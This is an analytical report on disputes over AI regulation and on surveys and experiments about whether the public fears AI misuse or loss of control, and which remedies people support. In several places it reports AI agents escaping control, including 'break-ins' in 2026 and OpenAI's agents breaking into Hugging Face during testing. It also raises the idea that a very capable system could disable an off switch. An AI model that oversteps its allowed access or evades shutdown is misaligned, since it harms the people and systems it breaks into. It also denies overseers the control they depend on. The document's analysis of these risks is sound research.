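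Liability is a good remedy for a faulty chatbot but a poor one for catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and no one would survive human extinction to bring a claim. The argument about regulatory capture can't be settled separately from the argument about risk. If the danger is as great as Amodei believes, the law has to act before the harm occurs; otherwise, the critics are right that audits are mostly a burden.

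In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the fixed-cost argument by proposing simple rules with thresholds that would exempt start-ups, The Decoder reports. His answer is strong where the rules cover only the largest models. It is weaker for a start-up that hopes to build a large model later, and weaker still for companies that give models away. According to the Townhall column, Meta is the rival with the most to lose because of its open models. Meta could easily afford an audit, but it can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

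When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks replied the next day that Amodei should go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable AI, so if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they could slow down without the government's permission or an antitrust exemption. He added that if they made new regulation a condition of slowing down, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

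Altman partly agreed, and said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start. Both companies have since described delays that set them back. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "real competitive cost". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks. Outsiders can't easily judge how much either delay hurt the company. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

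OpenAI replies to Sacks that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Even in a duopoly, a company that slowed down alone would give the other a lead. Sacks's two complaints also conflict, because if only two companies are at the frontier, rules that apply only there would barely affect start-ups. He has a better case against broader rules, and VandeHei and Allen quote him in November saying that Amodei's plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

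Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that by then OpenAI wanted laboratories to agree on limits among themselves, while Anthropic wanted Congress to write them into law and give public agencies or licensed outsiders the power to block training. An agreement among competitors to slow down looks more like a cartel, while a law they helped to write looks more like regulatory capture. Any binding way to slow the whole industry would probably face at least one of these charges.

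The critics have a stronger argument when they ask who would do the checking. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should have staff inside AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A government would be wise to choose and pay the evaluators itself, though neither of these ties shows that an evaluation is wrong.

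Some of the other evidence of a plot is much weaker. The Townhall column reports that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared a former Anthropic employee's warning were foreign. Most X users live outside the United States, so one would expect about the same share for any post that spread widely.

Critics who see the warnings as marketing argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it warned about the race. Amodei himself wrote that if companies coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and his critics could reasonably cite this against him.

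But if Amodei only wanted to advertise, he would do better to stress misuse. Warnings about misuse make the product sound just as powerful, put the blame on customers, and provide a reason to restrict the open models that compete with Anthropic's. Warnings about loss of control could make customers doubt that the product will obey them and lead governments to halt its development. Amodei was also working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Most plausibly, he believes what he says, and some of his proposals would also help his company. People with no model to sell, such as Hinton and Yudkowsky, give warnings at least as severe.

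Sacks himself fears a form of loss of control. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduces, he said his biggest worry was a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He was referring to Anthropic, and he called such training "a recipe for Frankenstein".

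## Do public fears match or follow what prominent people say?

Executives and scientists who warn about AI hope to change people's minds, and critics such as David Sacks presumably object because they expect the warnings to work. Researchers can fairly easily check whether the public and prominent people say they fear the same things. Finding out whether one group got its fears from the other is much harder, because both follow the same news and have seen the same films, so their fears could match even if neither had listened to the other.

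### Americans and the people on *Time*'s list

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the hopes and fears of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people *Time* magazine named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The researchers recruited the Americans through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and chose a sample that resembled the country in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They took the hopes and fears of the people on the list from the magazine's interviews.

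The American participants wrote down what they feared about AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. The right-hand column uses the definitions from the start of this report.

| Fear | Mentions | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 | Systemic risk |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 | Mostly misuse |
| Misinformation | 55 | Misuse or reliability |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 49 | Loss of control |
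| Decline in inventive thinking | 42 | Systemic risk |
| Lack of transparency | 27 | Other |
| Bias | 26 | Reliability |
| Overreliance on AI | 20 | Systemic risk |
| AI gaining consciousness | 19 | Perhaps loss of control |
| Loss of privacy | 17 | Misuse or systemic risk |
| Global conflicts | 17 | Misuse or systemic risk |
| Less social connection | 11 | Systemic risk |

Moreira and colleagues write in their abstract that "The public fears AI getting out of control", which is a poor summary of their counts. Job loss came up almost three times as often, and uncontrollable AI ranked fourth, with about 10% of the 493 mentions in their table. Adding every mention of AI gaining consciousness would raise that share to 14%. The paper also reports men as less hopeful than women in its results but more hopeful in its discussion, so its counts are more trustworthy than its text.

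Misuse's lead over loss of control depends on what "irresponsible use" means. The category includes crime, unauthorised surveillance, and exploitation by companies and governments, which are misuse, but also AI's energy consumption, which isn't, and intellectual property violations, which may or may not be. Most people who mentioned misinformation were thinking of deepfakes. If every answer in the irresponsible use and misinformation categories were about misuse, it would have 121 mentions, or 25%. If only half were, it would have about 60, still more than uncontrollable AI on its own. So misuse probably came up more often than loss of control, as it did when Civiqs asked Americans why AI was unsafe.

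The people on *Time*'s list also mentioned jobs most often (13 times), followed by privacy (12) and irresponsible use (11). Loss of control isn't among the main themes that Moreira and colleagues found in the interviews. Ordinary Americans therefore seem to talk about uncontrollable AI more than the most influential people in the field do, but this may be because *Time*'s journalists tailored each interview to the person's achievements. Someone who campaigns for artists' rights, for example, would have talked mostly about those.

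Moreira and colleagues also suggest that the people on the list emphasise regulation to deflect attention from making money. But counting the themes people raise can't show why they raise them, and only 31% of those on the list came from industry.

### Forty statements and a vote

Later in the session, participants voted on 20 hopes and 20 fears that people on the list had expressed. Each participant saw ten random pairs of statements and chose from each pair the one they would wish "we" had spent money on when looking back in ten years. To catch careless answers, the researchers added a fake fear, that AI would turn all humans into pineapples overnight, and excluded anyone who voted for it.

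Concerns about control were more prominent here than in participants' own words. Avoiding AI that operates without human oversight ranked 3rd of the 40 statements, and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked 6th. However, these statements are not necessarily about losing control of AI, since "oversight" could just mean a doctor checking a diagnosis, and terrorists could use an obedient AI to destroy humanity. Fears closer to misuse ranked similarly, with avoiding AI that can be used to cause violence 5th and preventing AI from centralising power in a few hands 9th.

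These gaps are too small to mean much. With 330 people casting ten votes each, every statement appeared in about 165 contests, so its win rate has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. The difference between 3rd and 6th place could easily be due to chance.

Avoiding the use of AI to develop novel pathogens ranked 34th, below removing bias from hiring, although Gates now considers this kind of weapon the most urgent danger. This gap is much harder to attribute to chance. The wording may have lowered the statement's rank. It doesn't mention terrorists or deaths, and "using AI to develop novel pathogens" sounds like a research programme that somebody could decline to fund. People who ranked preventing violence 5th would probably worry about a plague if someone described what it would do.

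Participants had to read the views of at least five people on the list before they voted, and every statement they voted on came from someone on the list. The vote therefore shows which of these prominent people's worries Americans endorse after reading some of their views. The written answers are better evidence of what participants already feared, because they wrote them before seeing anyone else's views.

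Moreira and colleagues used the vote to score how well different groups on the list agreed with the public. If members of a group mentioned statement *i* a total of *m* times, and the public ranked it at position *r* (from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom), the group's score before a final adjustment is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

A score near 0 means the group talks about what the public ranks highest, and random choices would score 0.5. A group that mentioned human oversight twice and pathogens once would score about 0.32. People under 38 agreed most with the public, followed by academics and non-billionaires.

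The list included only 11 billionaires, and the score mixes hopes with fears, so the mismatch is weak evidence that billionaires such as Musk and Gates have different fears from everyone else. Moreira and colleagues attribute this mismatch mainly to the billionaires' hopes for productivity and leisure, which they contrast with the public's fear of job loss. This explanation is doubtful, because the public ranked making people "more productive and efficient" 7th.

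### Do the public and AI experts agree?

AI experts are much less worried than the American public about job loss, but about equally worried about several other harms. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of both groups from the summer and autumn of 2024. In these surveys, 56% of U.S. adults were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts. The public was also much more concerned about the loss of human connection (57%, compared with 37% of experts). Experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information (70%, compared with 66%), and 55% of each group had this level of concern about bias.

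The listed dangers closest to misuse are impersonation and the misuse of personal data. About two thirds of experts were highly concerned about impersonation and six in ten about data misuse, and the public was more concerned about both. None of the specific concerns involved AI escaping human control.

The German study by Brauner and colleagues asked members of the public and academic experts about both AI misuse and loss of control. Participants judged whether each development would happen within ten years and how much of a risk it posed to them personally. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which one step of the original six-point scale equals 40 points.

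| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

Both the public and the experts rated criminal misuse a greater risk than loss of control, the public by 11 points and the experts by 34. Each participant rated only some of the scenarios, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. By a rough calculation, each gap is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

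The public and the experts disagree more clearly about likelihood. On average, the public leaned towards expecting that humans would be unable to control AI within ten years, and the experts leaned against it by a similar amount. These different forecasts may explain much of the difference in fear.

Both groups also rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk than criminal misuse. Since nobody would survive the destruction of humanity, they must have considered how likely each outcome was as well as how bad it would be for them. People often seem to do the same when a pollster asks how worried they are.

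Brauner and colleagues found their experts partly through their own academic contacts, and 77 of the 119 were in Germany. These experts rarely make headlines, unlike Amodei and Altman. In September 2026, both executives gave loss of control more weight than they had before, but CBS News and Quinnipiac found that month that more Americans worried about misuse than about loss of control. Americans therefore ranked the two fears more like a group of mostly German academics than like the best-known executives in the field. This is some evidence that the public doesn't simply repeat what executives say, although a new emphasis may need more than a few weeks to spread.

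### Loss of control in the newspapers

Journalists were writing about loss of control long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to label each one for particular hopes and fears. The share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years the study covered.

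The tripling started from a very low level. The labellers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year. A mention counted even if only one of the three labellers saw it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military AI and found that about a fifth of those it picked out didn't belong. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, so a regular reader would have seen far more good news about AI than warnings.

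In one of their examples, from 2009, the newspaper reported that a group of computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI, was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The example shows how the fear could get into print because experts were worried, even though nobody had lost control of anything. The story seems to have been about a meeting at Asilomar in California, and Horvitz himself co-wrote the study that came out of that meeting.

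According to Brauner and colleagues, Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' public statements can make people more aware of threats such as existential risk, and that this awareness may owe more to what experts say than to anything AI has done. That has been harder to argue since the break-ins of 2026.

The newspaper study fits their argument but can't confirm it. Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion because no comparable record goes back as far, but they didn't measure what its readers believed. Films as well as experts could have spread the fear, and the instructions to the labellers explained loss of control with two fictional examples, Skynet from the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*. The period includes Musk's warnings of 2014, but yearly counts can't show whether he caused any of the rise. The list of fears had no category for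 crime, so the study can't show whether coverage of misuse grew faster.

Expert warnings have since become far more common, and their effect on the public is disputed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter of 2023, the statement on extinction risk that leading scientists and executives signed that May, and Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This evidence suits the case its authors, who work for advocacy and campaign groups, want to make, which is that campaigners should talk about children and jobs. Few people who fear losing control of AI would type "AI extinction" into a search engine, so the low search numbers don't show that the warnings failed.

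In YouGov's British tracker, by contrast, fear of extinction from AI jumped in 2023, which suggests that the public follows prominent people's warnings. But ChatGPT had become famous only months before the warnings, so the tracker can't separate their effects. An experiment can separate them, because the researcher decides who gets the warning.

### What happens when people read a warning?

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. They were testing a complaint made by critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who urged people in a 2023 editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial.

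The researchers ran the three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not tone. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none, and then rated what AI might do. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, reused measures from the first two.

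| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

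The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it a few would probably pass the test by luck.

The first row is the best evidence that warnings can cause fear of AI catastrophe. An increase of a quarter of a point is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not moving. That is a modest effect for five alarming headlines in a row with nothing to contradict them, and it might have faded by the following week.

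The only real sign of distraction is the −0.42 from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened. But the estimate changed sign in the larger third experiment, so the drop was probably due to chance. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is about as much as the results support.

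Oddly, participants thought that existential outcomes, if they happened, would have roughly the same impact as immediate ones, although it is hard to see how job losses could matter as much as a threat to humanity. They may have given any serious outcome a high number. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, which suggests that people distinguish the two. But this distinction differs from the one between loss of control and misuse, because only some of the immediate harms were misuse.

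The experiments also can't settle whether talk of extinction distracts governments, because regulators with limited staff have to choose between risks even if readers can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that the findings leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### An evening with Nate Soares

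On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience's views before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

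The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a median can move a whole band when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16%. People in the Harvard survey were also told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

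Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. This pattern makes sense if the arguments were new to the newcomers and familiar to the experts, and it suggests that a warning may have less effect each time people hear it.

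The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to Soares's arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they felt they were expected to. The question was also about extinction from "future AI advances", which covers misuse as well as loss of control. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, although readers can watch the recording and judge the event for themselves.

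### Does human-like language make AI scarier?

Musk compared AI to a demon, and many experts say that AI systems "want" or "decide" things. Critics worry that such language misleads people about what AI is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes what people believe. Between January and May 2026, the researchers had Americans on Prolific read seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on YouTube. They randomly assigned each person to a version that described AI in human terms or one that didn't. For example, some people read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

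The wording made little or no difference. These four groups had 718 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, favoured no effect on almost every measure, including fear of losing control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Longer and more vivid descriptions didn't significantly change people's ratings in the Clearer Thinking study either.

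Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The data fitted a real change about 147,000 times better than no change for the first result, and about 37 times better for the second. So people's views can shift in a single sitting, and what a text says seems to matter more than whether it describes AI as if it were a person.

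The Doomsday result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe, but the test was weak. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later statements were harder to agree with, they would have hidden a real increase in fear. The result on safety testing has the same problem, since the later questions might have invited more doubt. The problem doesn't affect the question about society, which was the same both times, or the comparison of the two styles of language, because both groups answered the same questions.

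### Would it matter if the warning came from Musk or Gates?

None of these studies can answer this question.

| Study | Can it show cause? | Did it vary the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues | No, it compares two groups | No |
| Brauner and colleagues | No, it compares two groups | No |
| Fast and Horvitz | No, it tracks news coverage | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Weakly, with the same people before and after | No, Soares was the only guest |
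| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, for the topic of headlines | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes for human-like language, less clearly for the Doomsday packet | No |

The Harvard study comes closest, since it involved a named speaker with a public reputation, Soares. But nobody else gave the same talk to a similar audience, so there is no way to separate the effect of his name from that of his arguments. Most of the newcomers may not have heard of him before that month.

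Public fear could also influence what prominent people say. Chief executives and politicians who read that most Americans fear AI have a reason to sound worried too. This can't easily explain Musk's 2014 warnings, which came before most of the polling, but it might partly explain why several executives became more outspoken in 2026. Or the public and the executives may both have reacted to the same events.

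An inexpensive experiment could answer much of this question. Researchers could write one warning about terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen and another about an AI system that nobody can switch off, and attribute each at random to Musk, to Gates, to an unnamed engineer or to nobody. They would then ask every participant about both dangers, immediately afterwards and again a month later. They would also need to ask beforehand what each participant thought of Musk and Gates. Musk has passionate admirers and critics, so his name could make a warning more convincing to half the country and less convincing to the other half, and the average would show no effect.

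## Does the kind of fear affect what people want done about AI?

Americans support remedies for both misuse and loss of control by large margins, but it is much less clear whether people choose remedies according to what they fear. If they did, people who fear misuse would want to limit access to the most capable models and punish those who abuse them, while people who fear losing control would want companies to build AI more slowly and humans to supervise it, since punishing users would not stop a system that does harm without being told to.

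### Slower development and human control

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a US poll that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published on 8 October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

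Slower development and human oversight are both remedies for loss of control, but some people want only one of them. If about 80% want human control and 64% think AI is developing too fast, at least roughly 16% must want human control without thinking development is too fast. Many of them are probably Republicans, because only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats, but most people in both parties considered human control important.

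The 80% figure also doesn't show that eight in ten Americans fear losing control of AI, because respondents could call every goal important. None of the reported goals was about stopping criminals or terrorists, and such a goal might have scored just as high. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. If he told a pollster that human control was very important, the pollster couldn't tell whether he was thinking of his job or of *The Terminator*.

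Fewer people support slowing AI down than keeping it under control, but few object to slowing it down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or didn't answer. When asked which was more important for the country, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

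These results don't fit well with the idea that the remedy people want depends on what they fear. In the CBS News poll that month, misuse was a more common worry than losing control of AI, yet people also wanted to slow AI down, which is supposed to be the remedy for loss of control. This doesn't refute the idea, because neither poll seems to have made people choose between slowing development and restricting access.

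Most of the demand for a slower pace also predates the summer's break-ins, the first well-known example of AI agents doing damage that nobody had ordered. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% held that view in February, while 16% were not sure. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48.9% of Americans said AI development was too fast and 18.6% were not sure.

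### Questions from a group that wants regulation

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asks some questions about misuse and others about loss of control, which makes its polling unusually useful for comparing the two fears. On 10–11 June 2026 it polled 1,007 likely voters online, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. One question described government experts testing "whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". These are all forms of misuse, and 59% supported the tests. In another question, 84% of voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed.

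| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Did voters see objections? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models before release | Misuse | Yes | 59% | 23% |
| Compulsory company tests before release, including for use by "bad actors" | Mainly misuse | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | Misuse | Yes | 64% | 16% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Loss of control | No | 84% | 7% |
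| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Loss of control | No | 82% | 8% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | Loss of control | No | 86% | 6% |

The remedies for loss of control lead by an average of 19 points, but the questions about them were framed more favorably. Before answering the first question, voters read that government testing could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI. They read no objection to the off switch, such as its cost or the possibility that a very capable system would disable it. Because the questions differ in style as well as in the danger they address, the gap doesn't show that people want more done about losing control than about misuse.

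The institute also gave voters an option that relies on punishing offenders. Under it, "All responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models", and developers would face no new rules. Only 8% chose this, while 78% preferred to make companies build in guardrails. This doesn't clearly contradict the expectation that people who fear misuse want to punish the culprits, because guardrails don't rule out punishing users as well. Voters were probably objecting to leaving companies without new rules.

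Support for stopping development depends on the alternative. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on building more powerful systems. When the other choice was guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. The guardrails would include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", so voters could choose them out of fear of either misuse or loss of control.

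### What perceived risk predicts

To tell whether what people want done about AI depends on what they fear, researchers need data on both from the same people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) has some of this data for 1,099 US adults who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023.

The survey measured perceived risk as a person's average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. A second scale measured support for campaigns and regulation to slow AI down. A third measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

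Bullock and colleagues also measured trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, because people who trust a company may see no need to regulate it. They then fitted two equations together, one for slowing AI down and one for bans, using a method that allows for the overlap between the two attitudes. In simplified form, each equation is

$$\text{support}=b_1\,\text{risk}+b_2\,\text{trust in government}+b_3\,\text{trust in companies}+b_4\,\text{trust in AI}+\text{controls}+\text{error}$$

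The controls include age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down and 0.59 in support for bans. On the original scales, people who scored one point higher on perceived risk scored about half a point higher on support for a slowdown and 0.6 points higher on support for bans.

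Those are big effects for an opinion survey. The controls alone explained 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. People who think AI is dangerous tend to want restraints on it, although a single survey can't show that fear is the cause.

The study doesn't separate the two fears, however. None of its four risk statements mentions misuse, and "harmful to me personally" could describe a fraudster with a cloned voice or a robot that attacks its owner. Answers to the four statements were also closely correlated, since the scale's Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between them. The policies all restrain developers, and none limits who can use a model or punishes people who abuse it.

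Some of the link may come from people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Respondents rated their agreement with two opposite statements, one supporting and one opposing government regulation that slows down AI development. They averaged 4.90 on the first, so fully consistent answers to the second would have averaged 3.10, but the actual average was 3.40. The difference is small, but this tendency may help explain why risk predicted support for bans better than support for a slowdown. The slowdown scale included the "oppose" statement, which partly offsets the tendency's effect, whereas every statement about bans was worded in favour.

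Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation. The coefficients are positive when other factors are held constant (0.16 for slowing AI down and 0.12 for bans), but without those controls, trust in government had almost no relation to support for a slowdown (a correlation of −0.05). People who trust governments on AI also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, and people with that trust tend to oppose restraints. Two people with the same fear might therefore want different remedies because they trust different institutions.

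### One policy for both fears

A voter who fears terrorists and a voter who fears rogue AI can support the same law, even if each thinks the other's fear is unfounded. For example, a law could require companies to submit each new model for testing before release. One team of testers would ask the model to help design a pathogen, to see whether it would assist a terrorist. Another would give it a long task and order it to stop halfway, to see whether it does. If the model failed either test, the government could delay its release.

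A law that requires a test just before release would protect better against terrorists than against rogue AI. Terrorists normally have to wait until a company releases a model, so the test comes in time. AI agents can escape control earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Voters who fear rogue AI therefore have more reason to demand checks during training. The questions about testing in the table cover only checks before release, so the answers would not show this difference.

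The same testing law could also appeal to people with neither fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would help against larger dangers too. It concedes that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would not help against a pathogen or a rogue AI agent.

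Export controls address only the fear of misuse, since they may keep advanced chips from a hostile state but can't stop an American owner from losing control of its own system. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans supported them, compared with 61% of Democrats. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on focus groups held that July and August, found conservatives more concerned than liberals that China would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. The group more worried about this kind of misuse therefore also seems more supportive of the policy meant to prevent it. However, these are group averages from different samples, and Republicans might support a tough policy on China whatever they thought of AI.

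The focus groups also produced evidence that people's fears do not closely match the policies they want. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing, a kill switch and stronger export controls, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. This finding may not hold for the whole country, because focus groups are small and these participants were reacting to messages written to win support for safety rules.

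A larger survey had a similar result. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of US adults said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative. So at least 29% wanted more regulation without expecting AI's effect to be negative.

### The missing test

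Most research on this subject divides people by how much they fear AI, not by what they fear. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), for example, compares people who see AI as a risk with people who see it as an opportunity. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it put safety ahead of innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky. But "safety" could mean safety from criminals using AI or from the AI itself.

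Lundgren and Tallberg also varied the setting, asking about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. People preferred safety to innovation about equally in all three, but they preferred government to company control only in policing and warfare. So the danger people have in mind may affect whom they want in charge more than how cautious they want to be. But the settings differ in many other ways, and none isolates misuse or loss of control.

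*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that collected much of the data needed to test directly whether the kind of fear affects what people want done. In October 2023, 396 US voters rated 18 dangers, including terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons and an AI that takes over the world's governments. They also said whether they wanted to speed up AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Ratings of the misuse dangers clustered together, and so did ratings of takeover, collapse and extinction. The paper doesn't report which cluster better predicts wanting a slowdown, but a researcher could check using the public data.

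The result would be rough. If the two fears correlate at *r* and leave a share *u* of the variation in people's preferred pace unexplained, the standard error of the difference between their coefficients is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2u}{n(1-r)}}$$

With 396 people, and plausible values of 0.5 for *r* and 0.7 for *u*, the coefficients would have to differ by about 0.17 for the difference to be statistically significant. Weighting the sample to resemble the electorate would raise that threshold to nearly 0.3, which is more than half the effect of perceived risk on support for a slowdown in the AIMS study. The survey also had no question about restricting access or punishing offenders, so it could test only half of the expectation.

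No published study seems to have measured how each fear relates to support for each remedy. People may choose remedies that suit their particular fear, or worried people may support almost any restraint, whatever worries them. A campaigner who warns about rogue AI to win support for a slowdown is assuming that this would work better than warning about bioterrorists using AI, and there is no good evidence that it would.
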